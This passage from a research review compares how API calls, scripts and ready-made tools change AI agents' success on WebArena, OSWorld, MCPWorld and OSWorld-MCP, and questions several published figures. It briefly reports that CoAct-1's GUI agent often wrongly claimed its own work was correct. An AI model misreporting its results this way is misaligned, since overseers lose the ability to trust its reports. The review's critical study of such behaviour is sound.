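| Shop administration | 20.3% | 39.7% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

Ni and colleagues report a 55% relative improvement over direct API calls, from 29.2% to 45.3%. But the 29.2% includes the Reddit clone, which they left out of their own evaluation because it had no documentation. On the four sites in the table, the older API-only agent averages 32.4%, which reduces the lead from 16 points to 13.

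They also changed the grading, so that an agent could pass a page-check task by reporting the right content. Regrading raised the hybrid agent's score by 3 to 5 points per site, but they couldn't regrade the older API-only agent because they had no logs from it. If its score would have risen by the same amount, the prepared functions added about 2 points on GitLab, 9 on the map, 11 on the shop and 15 on shop administration. Only the last two gains are larger than chance would normally produce. Even these two estimates may be too high, because an agent that can't open pages probably benefits more from the new grading than a hybrid does.

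The clearest gains are on the two sites where the documentation was only fair, which fits the idea that documentation matters. The average adjusted gain, about 9 points, is close to the 11 bad calls per 100 tasks in the earlier error analysis, though the match could be a coincidence. However, the functions also changed things other than the clarity of the documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is better than GPT-4o at writing code, tested and repaired them, so some of its ability was built into the tools. A function designed for a specific use also saves the agent some planning.

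An agent can fail a task even when its API calls succeed. Ni and colleagues found that 98% to 99% of the 2024 hybrid's function calls succeeded on the shop and its administration pages, yet the hybrid passed only about a quarter of the shop's tasks. When their own agent worked on the administration pages, the API returned very long replies. The system cut these short to fit the model's input, which may have removed the information the agent needed.

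The functions cut the average cost per task from $1.20 with direct API calls to $0.12, because the agent no longer had to keep long documentation in its context at every step. Preparing the functions costs extra, but it only has to be done once per site unless the API changes.

### Learning tools from the interface

These gains require a site to have an API with documentation, or source code from which someone can write the documentation. Many sites offer neither to outsiders, so some researchers have tried to build tools by having an agent explore a site first.

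*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) created what it calls APIs for the WebArena sites, but each is a Python function that operates the browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. Calling a function saves the agent some decisions, but the function clicks and types just as the agent would, so it gives no new access to the site's data.

Zheng and colleagues' agent proposes a short, reusable skill, such as opening the customer reviews, and practices it on the site. A language model judges from the screenshots and actions whether the attempt worked. If it did, the model turns the actions into a function, tests it and corrects errors. Zheng and colleagues allowed 160 rounds of this per site, and later functions could call earlier ones.

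Adding the learned functions to a GPT-4o browsing agent raised its success rate from 22.6% to 29.8% on the 764 single-site tasks, a gain of 55 tasks, or about three standard errors. The gain was 12 percentage points on Reddit, 7 on both the shop and shop administration, and 6 on the map, but only 4 on GitLab, where the official API had helped most. The functions GPT-4o had built also raised the success rate of the weaker GPT-4o mini, from 9.2% to 14.1%.

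The agents' ten-step limit may have contributed to the gain, because one call to a learned function could replace several clicks. The test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the browsing agent had more steps.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their agent with the official APIs. The learned functions did about as well as these on the Reddit clone and the shop, but worse on GitLab and the map. This comparison is better evidence for the value of a good API than the 2024 ratings alone, because only the source of the tools differed. However, it covers only four sites, and Song and Graham Neubig worked on both this paper and the 2024 study.

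On four live websites, for drugs, flights, cooking and cars, the functions raised average success from 40.2% to 56.2%. With only 57 tasks, chance could explain the difference. Success did not improve on the car site, although in four of its nine tasks the functions brought the agent to the right place before it failed the final steps. The agent also sometimes overlooked a suitable function or gave it the wrong input. For example, when asked for cookies without nuts, it searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing. Two authors work at Cisco Research, and Cisco supported the project with a gift.

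*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) takes a similar approach but tries to avoid the clicks. The system explores a site, identifies functions such as search, sorting and posting, and writes a tool for each. It then checks whether the site puts the user's choices into the page address. If a search page's address contains the query, category and sort order, the tool can build that address directly and skip the form. The address is in effect an undocumented endpoint, although it returns a web page instead of structured data.

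The agent scored 50.1% on WebArena, which Prabhu and colleagues compare with 38.9% for the 2024 hybrid. But the agent used GPT-5, a much stronger model than the hybrid's GPT-4o, and they report no WebArena score for the same agent without tools. The 11-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much the tools added.

They did run matched comparisons on a classified-ads site with 234 tasks from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images:

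| Model | Without tools | With discovered tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Each gain is well within sampling error for two separate runs, though all three are in the same direction. The reduction in steps was clearer, with GPT-5-mini's average falling from 8.9 to 6.5. GPT-5-mini scored 66.0% when the researchers demonstrated the tools themselves instead of having an agent discover them, so better tools may produce larger gains.

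The conference version of *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a test on 139 real websites, far more than the four live sites in *SkillWeaver*. The system found 252 tools, fewer than two per site on average, and improved success by 20.5% over a baseline without tools. The approach still depends on what each site allows, and the earlier version of the paper lists anti-bot systems, major redesigns and complicated editors among the obstacles.

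Exploration also uses computing time that an agent could spend on its tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested this trade-off on four WebArena sites with three recent models. It compared a plain agent with agents that used AWM, ASI (which saves routines as programs) or a memory module called ReasoningBank. Each agent had the same limit on total tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The plain agent matched or beat all three in overall success, often with fewer tokens. Learned routines did help on some sites where tasks had a repeating structure.

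That test did not include *SkillWeaver* or *WALT*, which build their tools before the tasks begin and can spread the work of building them over many later uses. It still weakens any comparison that counts only the steps taken during the task. Lou and colleagues ran larger controlled tests the same year to see whether tools bring consistent gains at all.

### Using a site's internal API

Many web pages load their data through internal endpoints that the site's owner never publicly documented. A program can find these endpoints by recording the browser's traffic and then call them directly. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that collects such endpoints in a shared index and charges agents for searching it and installing what they find. Tham works at Unbrowse AI, and Garcia and Hahn are at the National University of Singapore.

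On 94 websites, Unbrowse took an average of 0.95 seconds to fetch a piece of information, such as a price or a weather report, compared with 3.4 seconds for a browser script. Neither figure includes the time a language model would take to decide what to do, and the Unbrowse paper gives no task success rates comparable with WebArena's. The tests covered only reading information, not posting, buying or deleting.

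The test conditions favored Unbrowse. The websites came from its own index, timing began after two warm-up rounds, and Tham and colleagues excluded tasks for which the browser script could not produce the same output. On 20 websites new to the system, finding and using an endpoint took 12.4 seconds on average. At those speeds, an agent would need about four later requests to make up the lost time. The system found no usable endpoint on two of the 20, although the paper starts from the claim that every modern website has internal APIs.

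Access is less dependable than with an official API because a site can change an internal endpoint without notice. The typical speedup was 6.8 times on unprotected sites but only 2.1 times on those with strong bot protection. Tham and colleagues did not test sites that block all traffic from outside a browser. They also acknowledge that using a site's endpoints without its agreement is a legal gray area.

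Coverage remains a problem too, because recorded traffic contains only the requests that someone's actions triggered. If nobody deletes a review during recording, for example, the log won't contain the request for deleting one. *APISENSOR* (2026), which describes another system for finding APIs in traffic logs, gives incomplete coverage as its main limitation. Its researchers generated traffic by using the sites normally and clicking around, which doesn't guarantee that every endpoint appears.

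## August 2025: Python and Bash scripts added to a GUI agent on OSWorld

A desktop agent can change many files and settings with a script in Python or in Bash, the command language of Linux, because they are on the computer it controls. This lets it bypass the interface without a list of API endpoints. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scripts add to a GUI agent on OSWorld. Linxin Song, who led this work at the University of Southern California and Salesforce, is a different researcher from Yueqi Song, who led the 2024 WebArena study.

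The hybrid agent in *CoAct-1* completed 60.76% of the OSWorld tasks, more than any other system in the paper's comparison. The conference version (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result. This was a leading score in August 2025, but the best agents have since passed 80%.

### How CoAct-1 divides a task

CoAct-1 consists of three agents, all running on OpenAI models. The Orchestrator plans the work and runs on o3, a reasoning model. The Programmer writes scripts and runs on the smaller o4-mini. The GUI Operator clicks and types, using computer-use-preview, a model trained to operate screens. A task goes through these steps:

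1. The Orchestrator receives the user's request and a screenshot, describes what is on the screen and writes a plan.
2. It gives one part of the task to the Programmer or the GUI Operator. For file operations, such as editing a spreadsheet, its prompt requires it to try the Programmer first.
3. The Programmer writes a script, reads the output and corrects the script if necessary, for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator instead takes one action per screenshot, for up to 25 actions.
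4. The agent reports back, and the system clears its memory of that part.
5. The Orchestrator checks the result and hands out the next part, for up to 15 rounds in all.

These limits allow at most 15 × 25 = 375 actions, but every run ended before 150.

Song, Dai and colleagues describe both the Programmer and the GUI Operator as returning a summary and a screenshot. In the Orchestrator's prompt, however, the Programmer returns only a summary, which another model writes from the log of its scripts. An open application may also keep showing the old version of a file after a script has changed it. The Orchestrator therefore has to ask the GUI Operator to reopen the file and then check the new screenshot itself. The team had the Orchestrator do this check because the GUI Operator often wrongly reported that its own work was correct.

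This check can still miss errors, because the Orchestrator sees only the final screen. If the GUI Operator mistypes a value in a spreadsheet and then scrolls down, the error is no longer visible.

### Code only, GUI only and both

Song, Dai and colleagues also ran CoAct-1 with only the Programmer and with only the GUI Operator:

| Task type | Code only | GUI only | Both | Both compared with GUI only |
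|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (LibreOffice) | 40.88% | 43.50% | 64.80% | +21.3 points |
| Multiple applications | 29.63% | 35.68% | 47.87% | +12.2 |
| Daily (Chrome, Thunderbird mail, VLC media player) | 16.17% | 58.80% | 66.51% | +7.7 |
| Professional (GIMP image editor, VS Code) | 53.06% | 69.38% | 71.82% | +2.4 |
| Operating system | 62.50% | 79.16% | 75.00% | −4.2 |
| All tasks | 35.73% | 50.68% | 60.76% | +10.1 |
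| Average steps per completed task | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 | −1.05 steps |

Adding scripts raised the overall number of tasks solved by 36 out of 361, nearly three standard errors for the difference between two separate runs. The comparison is close to matched, since the hybrid differs from the GUI-only version mainly in having the Programmer and the instructions for using it.

The GUI-only version almost certainly kept the Orchestrator, because computer-use-preview alone scored only 31.38% with a 100-step limit. If so, having o3 plan the work added about 19 points, nearly twice as much as the scripts did. When o4-mini replaced o3 as the Orchestrator, the hybrid's score fell from 60.76% to 43.43%, below that of the GUI-only version with o3. Using the stronger o3 as the Programmer too made no clear difference, with the hybrid scoring 58.72%.

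The step counts should be compared with caution because they cover only completed tasks, and each version completed a different set. The code-only agent's average of 1.14 steps comes from tasks that one or two scripts could finish.

The hybrid averaged 10.15 steps per completed task, only about one fewer than the GUI-only version's 11.20. Song, Dai and colleagues compare the hybrid with GTA-1, a rival GUI agent that averaged 15.22 steps, and attribute the saving of about five steps to code. About four of those steps probably have some other cause, because the GUI-only version saved them without scripts.

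### Why code alone lost to the GUI

On OSWorld, the agent passed 183 tasks using only the GUI and 129 using only code. The order was reversed on WebArena, where the API-only agent passed about twice as many tasks as the browsing agent.

Code alone completed 54 fewer tasks than the GUI, and daily applications account for about 33 of that difference. On office tasks, the two were only about three tasks apart.

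The Programmer had no documented API endpoints for any application, whereas the WebArena agent had them for each site. Song, Dai and colleagues suggest that adding endpoints could help with Chrome and Thunderbird. A Python library can edit the cells of a spreadsheet file, but a general-purpose script has no equally simple way to work with a page already open in the browser.

CoAct-1's GUI-only version was also a much stronger agent than the simple browsing agent on WebArena. It had a specialized model and a capable planner, and it scored 50.68% on OSWorld, while the browsing agent scored 14.8% on WebArena. The scores without a GUI were much closer, at 29.2% for API calls on WebArena and 35.73% for scripts on OSWorld. The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the stronger GUI agent probably explains part of why the GUI scored higher than scripts on OSWorld but lower than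 API calls on WebArena.

Grading is an unlikely explanation, because OSWorld is the more lenient of the two toward agents that avoid the interface.

### Where the scripts helped

The published gains for office and daily applications are somewhat too high. For the hybrid, Song, Dai and colleagues seem to have averaged the application scores in each group without accounting for how many tasks each application has. Weighting the hybrid's published scores by the number of tasks gives 62.4% overall instead of 60.76%, a difference of about six tasks. The same calculation reproduces the totals for the other two versions.

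*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for CoAct-1 with a 100-step limit that do add up to its published total for that limit. The office score is 62.93%, compared with 64.80% in the original table. Using the lower score reduces the gain on office tasks from 21 points to about 19, and the remaining tasks then imply a gain of about 3 points on daily applications instead of 8.

With these corrections, office work accounts for about 23 of the hybrid's 36 additional tasks, and work across several applications accounts for about 11. The other three groups together add only two or three. The office gain is about three standard errors, but the gain on work across several applications is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

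Scripts help most with office files, probably because they replace many GUI steps. To copy part of a large spreadsheet into a new file, a GUI agent has to find the right table, set filters, select cells and work through a save dialog, and any wrong click can spoil the result. A script can do all of this at once. Tasks with several applications also suit scripts because they often require the agent to move data between files.

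The drop on operating-system tasks is one task out of 24, far too small to show that scripts hurt performance. Scripts may add little on these tasks because even a GUI-only agent can type commands into a terminal.

The professional group's gain is also only one task. VS Code keeps its settings in text files, which are easy to edit with a script, but the agent still has to know what to change. In one failed task, the user wanted the cursor to stay in the debug console during debugging. The Programmer searched the settings for words such as "debug" and "console", but the relevant setting controls what happens when a program stops at a breakpoint. In another failed task, it found the right way to hide certain folders but changed the settings for one project instead of the user's general settings.

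### The lead over rival systems

CoAct-1's lead over other systems was smaller than its gain over its own GUI-only version:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 39.81% | 56.38% | 59.93% | 60.76% |
| Agent S2.5 | 38.98% | 54.21% | 55.98% | Not reported |
| GTA-1 | Not reported | 48.59% | 53.07% | Not reported |
| Jedi | 42.37% | 50.65% | 50.98% | Not reported |

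All four systems used o3 but combined it with different models for locating and operating things on the screen, so their scores don't isolate the effect of scripts. CoAct-1's 60.76% is usually compared with Agent S2.5's 55.98%, but CoAct-1 also had a higher step limit in that comparison. When both are limited to 100 steps, CoAct-1 leads by 4.0 points, about one standard error.

With 15 steps, CoAct-1 trailed Jedi by 2.6 points. Chance could also explain this gap, but it is surprising that a system with scripts had no advantage when steps were scarce. CoAct-1 scored higher than Jedi on office, operating-system and multi-application tasks, but lower on daily applications (42.30% to 57.49%) and professional ones (47.74% to 60.95%). It had to reopen files and check them on the screen, which may have used up some of its steps.

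### Scripts with other models

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent S3, which has no separate planner. Its GUI agent, running on GPT-5, decides when to call a coding agent and receives a report that lists what to check on the screen.

Adding the coding agent raised the success rate on OSWorld from 57.9% to 62.6%. It also reduced the average number of model calls per task from 41 to 35, and the average time from about 19 minutes to 15. The 4.7-point gain is about half of CoAct-1's, possibly because a better GUI agent leaves fewer tasks that only scripts can solve, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

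Passing work between code and the GUI can cause new errors. In one Agent S3 run, the task was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". The GUI agent didn't recognize the coding agent's changes, concluded that the code had failed and started the task over in the GUI. In a second run, it verified the changes and finished. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also saw GUI agents overwrite correct work in this way. They prompt the agent to close and reopen the application after a script edits a file, because reloading the file may not be enough.

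Yang, Jin and colleagues tested scripts with four open models that they had not trained to combine code and GUI actions. Each model ran in the same harness with a 50-step limit, first with only the GUI and then with Python and Bash added. The table compares the changes in success, in percentage points, with CoAct-1's published ones:

| Task type | CoAct-1 | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking |
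|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | +21.3 | −0.3 | −6.0 | +1.7 | +5.1 |
| Multiple applications | +12.2 | +2.2 | +5.4 | +3.2 | +9.2 |
| Daily | +7.7 | +1.3 | +1.6 | −11.9 | −4.6 |
| Professional | +2.4 | −2.0 | +13.5 | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| Operating system | −4.2 | 0.0 | +32.1 | +8.3 | +4.2 |
| All tasks | +10.1 | −0.1 | +3.6 | −1.5 | +3.8 |

None of the four overall changes is large enough to rule out chance. CoAct-1's large gain on office tasks does not recur in the other systems, so the ease of scripting office files does not fully explain it. Tasks that use multiple applications are the only group in which all five systems improved. Each of those gains is uncertain, but the fact that all five systems improved is some evidence that scripts help with such tasks.

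Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained to choose between code and the GUI. This fits their results with smaller open models but is too strong as a general rule, because CoAct-1 and Agent S3 gained from scripts without such training. Those two agents had stronger models and detailed prompts about when to use code.

OSWorld's grading may also understate the benefit of scripts. About a tenth of its tasks are meant to be impossible, but some are impossible only through the menus, and an agent that completes one of these with a script can be marked as failing.

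### Agents trained to mix actions

Yang, Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 31,000 examples from successful runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used both code and the GUI. The trained model scored 52.13% without code and 62.75% with it. This 10.6-point gain is close to CoAct-1's, but it may overstate the value of code, because the lower score comes from testing the model without a tool it had learned to rely on.

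In another test, code stayed available and only the training examples changed. A model trained on 10,000 GUI-only examples scored 57.56% and one trained on 10,000 mixed examples scored 60.61%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Two earlier projects trained hybrid agents that used ready-made functions instead of writing all their own code (see the next section). In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI had a language model write functions for common Ubuntu applications. The model identified the operations that example tasks needed, implemented them with Python libraries and tested the results. If the examples resembled OSWorld's tasks, the functions would suit the benchmark unusually well.

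Adding the functions to GPT-4o, without training the model, raised success on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2%, far more than chance would produce. The gain was 22 points on office tasks and 27 on professional applications, but only 3 on tasks that span several applications. CoAct-1, by contrast, gained almost nothing on professional applications and had a larger gain on tasks that span several applications. GPT-4o was a very weak GUI agent, so it had more failures that the functions could correct.

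Lai and colleagues then trained two 9-billion-parameter models, first to imitate successful runs and then by reinforcement learning, in which the models practiced on tasks that a program could grade. The models reached 48.1% and 48.9% on the original OSWorld. Lai and colleagues report no GUI-only result for either, so these scores don't measure how much the functions helped the trained models. In a separate series of runs, training raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model, which had the functions throughout, from 15.2% to 45.8%.

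*UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides matched figures for a trained hybrid agent. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Hong Kong, collected hundreds of functions from software manuals, existing agents and scripts written by a coding agent. Some functions only press a keyboard shortcut, while others set many spreadsheet cells at once. The researchers used o3 and a model that locates screen elements to produce 26,800 successful runs, then trained models on selected steps from those runs.

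| Agent | Step limit | GUI only | With functions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraCUA-7B, before reinforcement learning | 15 | 25.1% | 27.0% | 9.24 → 8.46 |
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 50 | 44.0% | 48.2% | 15.53 → 13.22 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the functions added 1.9 points, which could be chance even though the scores are averages of four runs. The model it was trained from scored 23.4%, and training accounted for almost half of the total improvement over that score even with the functions switched off. The stronger system gained more from the functions and called more kinds of them. If functions mainly helped weak GUI agents, one would expect the weaker system to gain more.

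Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score further, from 27.0% to 28.9%. Each successful run earned a reward of 1, plus 0.3 if the agent had used a function. Despite this bonus, the agent used functions less often during training. The number of failed runs with a function call fell from 122 to 66, while the number of successful runs with one rose by 5%, which suggests that many of the earlier calls had been mistakes.

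The largest UltraCUA model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 41.0%, compared with 33.3% for the model it was built on, both with a 15-step limit. The UltraCUA paper does not report the model's score with the functions switched off, so the 7.7-point improvement combines the effects of training and functions.

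## 2025: ready-made application tools added to GUI agents

An agent that writes its own scripts has to know how to program each application. Ready-made tools remove that requirement, and two 2025 benchmarks measured how much they help agents that can also click and type.

### MCPWorld

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the same three-way comparison as the 2024 WebArena study, but on desktop software. Its benchmark, released in June 2025 and separate from OSWorld, has 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, including the code editor VS Code, the 3D modeling program Blender and the reference manager Zotero. A typical easy task is to rename a scene in the recording program OBS Studio. The tools came mostly from existing MCP servers, which are programs that offer an application's functions to a model. Outside developers had written many of these servers, and the servers varied in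 how much of each application they covered.

Because the programs are open source, Yan and colleagues could put their checks inside them. If the task is to pause a program at a certain line in VS Code, the evaluator detects the pause as it happens, without inspecting the screen or a saved file afterwards. An agent therefore gets credit for the result whatever method it uses, which WebArena's page checks don't allow.

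The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had five minutes per task. Yan and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of steps a person needs in the interface:

| Steps for a person | Tasks | GUI only | Tools only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |
| All | 201 | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

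The hybrid passed 151 tasks, compared with 142 for the GUI-only agent. The gap of 4.5 points is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Seven of the nine additional passes were on the longest tasks and none were on the shortest. On tasks of 5 to 10 steps, Yan and colleagues report figures that show two more passes with tools than without. They nevertheless write that adding tools lowered success on these tasks, and they suggest that long tool descriptions distracted the agent.

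The tools-only agent did worst overall, but it passed two more of the longest tasks than the GUI-only agent. Yan and colleagues attribute 48% of its failures to functions the tools lacked and 47% to poor reasoning.

The five-minute limit per task may explain much of the hybrid's lead. The GUI-only agent ran out of time on 11 of the 59 tasks it failed, while the hybrid ran out of time on only one.

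All three agents could also run shell commands and edit files, even the one labeled GUI-only. When Yan and colleagues removed the shell and the file editor, the hybrid scored 65.5% and the GUI-only agent 67.0%, a difference of three tasks. On the longest tasks, the hybrid went from leading by seven tasks to trailing by two. The comparison without the shell and editor is the better test of what the tools add to clicking and typing, and it shows no gain. The tools may have been useful mainly in combination with the shell, but the differences are too small to establish that.

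### The tools and tasks in OSWorld-MCP

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds tools to the OSWorld benchmark. A team mostly from Peking University and Alibaba released it in October 2025. It has 158 tools for seven applications: LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs, VS Code, Chrome, VLC and the operating system. GIMP and Thunderbird have none because of constraints from the software versions in OSWorld.

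The tools do anything from a small action, such as setting the volume, to a whole job, such as building a pivot table. Installing a VS Code extension takes at least four actions through the interface but one with a tool.

Jia and colleagues reviewed the 361-task version of OSWorld and marked 250 tasks that at least one tool would make substantially more efficient, leaving 111 that no tool would. They also included 25 distractor tools to see whether agents could ignore them.

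At each step, an agent could take one of 11 GUI actions or call a tool. A retrieval system gave it only those of the 158 tools that were for the application in use. Jia and colleagues tested six models in one harness. They also tested Agent S2.5, which combines OpenAI's o3 with a separate model that locates things on the screen. They ran every setup three times with tools and three times without, and averaged the results.

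### Which agents gained

| Agent | GUI only, 15 steps | With tools | Gain | GUI only, 50 steps | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | +13.1 | 13.3% | 27.2% | +13.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | +12.1 | 12.8% | 25.2% | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% | 15.8% | +4.4 | 13.9% | 14.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 31.3% | +5.9 | 33.8% | 39.1% | +5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 32.0% | +4.1 | 34.0% | 38.4% | +4.4 |
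| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | +5.1 | 40.1% | 43.3% | +3.2 |
| Agent S2.5 | 36.7% | 42.1% | +5.4 | 47.1% | 49.5% | +2.4 |

Every agent scored higher with tools at both step limits. The gains of 12 to 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are far too large to be chance. If we treat the three runs as independent, a gap between two scores near 45% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 3.2-point gain and Agent S2.5's 2.4-point gain at 50 steps could both be chance. Later tests on this benchmark found the opposite effect for some agents. For example, according to *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), *ToolCUA* (2026) reports that just adding the tools can hurt a GUI agent.

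The two agents that gained most were capable models that were very weak at using the interface. o3, for example, reasons well but is bad at clicking. Its GUI-only scores were also low outside this harness, and *UltraCUA* lists it at 9.1% with 15 steps and 17.2% with 50. Agent S2.5 also runs on o3, yet it scored 36.7% at 15 steps without any tools. Its different harness and extra model for locating things on the screen therefore added about 28 points, more than twice what the tools added to o3 alone. Tools then added only 5.4 points to Agent S2.5 at 15 steps.

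Other tests fit this pattern. The functions that Lai and colleagues built helped GPT-4o, another poor GUI agent, far more than those in *UltraCUA* helped a stronger system based on o3. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL, which was almost as weak at the interface as o3 but gained little. With a 50-step limit, the tools raised its average number of steps from 30.5 to 37.2. Tools could correct many of a weak GUI agent's failures, but the model also has to be good at using them.

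The 111 tasks that no tool shortens provide a useful check. If the tools produce the gains by doing the work, the gains should be much larger on the other 250. These are the changes at 50 steps, in percentage points:

| Agent | 250 tasks that a tool can shorten | 111 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +18.0 | +4.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | +18.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.6 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | +5.1 | +5.8 |
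| Seed1.5-VL | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Agent S2.5 | +2.5 | +2.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 pass this test easily. For Qwen3-VL, Seed1.5-VL and Agent S2.5, the gains were about the same whether or not a tool could shorten the task. Jia and colleagues suggest that a tool can make a task easier without making it shorter, and that a list of irrelevant tools may steer an agent away from wrong approaches. The new prompt alone could also have helped. Chance could also explain the result, because a gap on only 111 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points even with three runs. So it isn't clear that the tools themselves caused the improvement in agents that were already good at using the interface.

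Agents also took fewer steps with tools. At the 50-step limit, o3's average fell from 44.8 to 32.1 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 24.7 to 20.1. Part of this drop probably comes from the higher success rate, because stuck agents tend to use up their steps.

Some of the scores later changed. The ICLR 2026 conference version of *OSWorld-MCP* gives o3 17.6% with tools at 15 steps instead of 20.4%, which cuts its gain to 9.3 points. It gives Claude 4 Sonnet 38.9% without tools and 45.0% with them at 50 steps, which nearly doubles its gain, to 6.1 points. The leaderboard in the project's code repository, X-PLUG's *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), also has different scores for the other four models, but the same ones for Agent S2.5. The weaker GUI agents still gain more from tools, but by a smaller margin. Revisions of two or three points are also a reason to treat gains of that size with caution.

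### The tool invocation rate

Jia and colleagues also wanted to measure how well agents decide when to use a tool. They defined a tool invocation rate (TIR):

TIR = (nₜ + n₉) / (Nₜ + N₉)

Here Nₜ is the 250 tasks that a tool can shorten, and nₜ is how many of them the agent completed using a tool. N₉ is the other 111 tasks, and n₉ is how many of those it completed without calling a tool. For Claude 4 Sonnet at 50 steps, nₜ is about 88 and n₉ is about 43, so it completed 131 of the 361 tasks, or 36.3%, the highest rate of any agent.

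The metric's name is misleading. *Screenshots or Tools?* says strong models invoke tools on only 36.3% of tasks, but 43 of the 131 tasks counted for Claude were counted because it did not use a tool. The rate also leaves out every failed task, however many tools the agent called. Claude was hardly reluctant to use tools. It succeeded on about 106 of the 250 tasks that a tool can shorten, and it used a tool in 88 of those successes, or 83%.

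Jia and colleagues found that agents with a higher TIR also had higher accuracy, and took this as support for the design of their tools. The correlation partly follows from how TIR is defined. Only successful tasks can count toward TIR, so an agent's TIR can never exceed its accuracy.

Dividing TIR by accuracy gives the share of an agent's successes in which its decision about tools matched the task's label. At 50 steps this share ranges from 71% to 84%, and Agent S2.5, the most accurate agent, has the lowest. By this measure, better decisions about tools were not associated with higher accuracy. But the measure leaves out failed tasks, where bad decisions about tools may have reduced accuracy the most.

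### How the tools are presented

Jia and colleagues then varied how they showed the tools to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 15 steps:

| Tools shown | All tasks | 250 tasks that a tool can shorten | 111 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Current application's tools, in alphabetical order | 20.5% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Current application's tools, in random order | 22.7% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
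| All 158 tools | 15.5% | 18.0% | 9.9% |

Showing Gemini all 158 tools lowered its score by 5 points, nearly two fifths of what it had gained from having tools. On the 250 tasks where a tool could help, its successes with a tool fell from about 51 to 31, while its successes without one rose from about 11 to 14. Jia and colleagues conclude that the long list of descriptions made the model less likely to use tools. The same problem could affect any assistant that loads every tool from every connected server into its prompt.

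Shuffling the tool descriptions raised the score by 2.2 points. Unexpectedly, the whole increase came from tasks where no tool saves any work. Jia and colleagues think the agent may pick up other ways to do a task from the order of the descriptions. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, and they tested only one model, so it is weak evidence that order matters. They kept alphabetical order as the standard so that all agents would see the same list.

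### Tasks that need several tools

The efficient route takes more than one tool call in 153 of the 361 tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy dropped sharply as the number of useful tools per task increased. It completed 16.7% of the tasks that needed four rounds of tool use.

Jia and colleagues infer that combining tools is harder for models than combining GUI actions. The evidence is mixed, because tasks with more useful tools are also harder in general. Claude's GUI-only accuracy fell on them too, reaching zero on the tasks that called for four rounds, where tools helped slightly. The better evidence is that Claude was less accurate with tools than without them in some groups of tasks where it took about the same number of steps either way.

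In one of the published examples, the agent had to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation and place the copies after the originals in the same order. Two of its calls failed because it gave the wrong target position, and it needed several more attempts to get the slides right.

In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. One call to the copying tool could have done it, but Gemini made the same call four times and kept switching between sheets. It still finished the task, whereas the GUI-only agent failed to select the column.

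A tool's error message can also help an agent correct a mistake. An agent converting an image of a receipt to a PDF guessed the wrong file name, and the tool returned an error that no such file existed. The agent listed the folder's contents, found the right name and tried again successfully.

### Where the tools came from

Jia and colleagues had o3 write code for every task in OSWorld, kept the code that worked, and had o3 turn it into 72 candidate tools. They took another 192 from existing collections, including the one by Lai and colleagues. Because some of the tools came from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, the set may fit OSWorld better than any set that an agent would find on an ordinary computer.

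They respond that they removed the tools that were too specific. Each of the 264 candidates needed approval from at least two reviewers with experience building GUI agents. The reviewers cut 106, some because they served only one task and others because they duplicated another tool. As further evidence that the remaining tools are generally useful, Jia and colleagues report that five models called 131 of the 133 non-distractor tools at least once.

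That evidence is weak, because models would also call tools tailored to the test. Several of the remaining tools closely match particular tasks. One fills blank spreadsheet cells with the value above, which is exactly what one OSWorld task requires. Another changes only the VS Code setting that CoAct-1's Programmer failed to find in the debug console task, and because the tool is named after that setting, its name reveals most of the answer.

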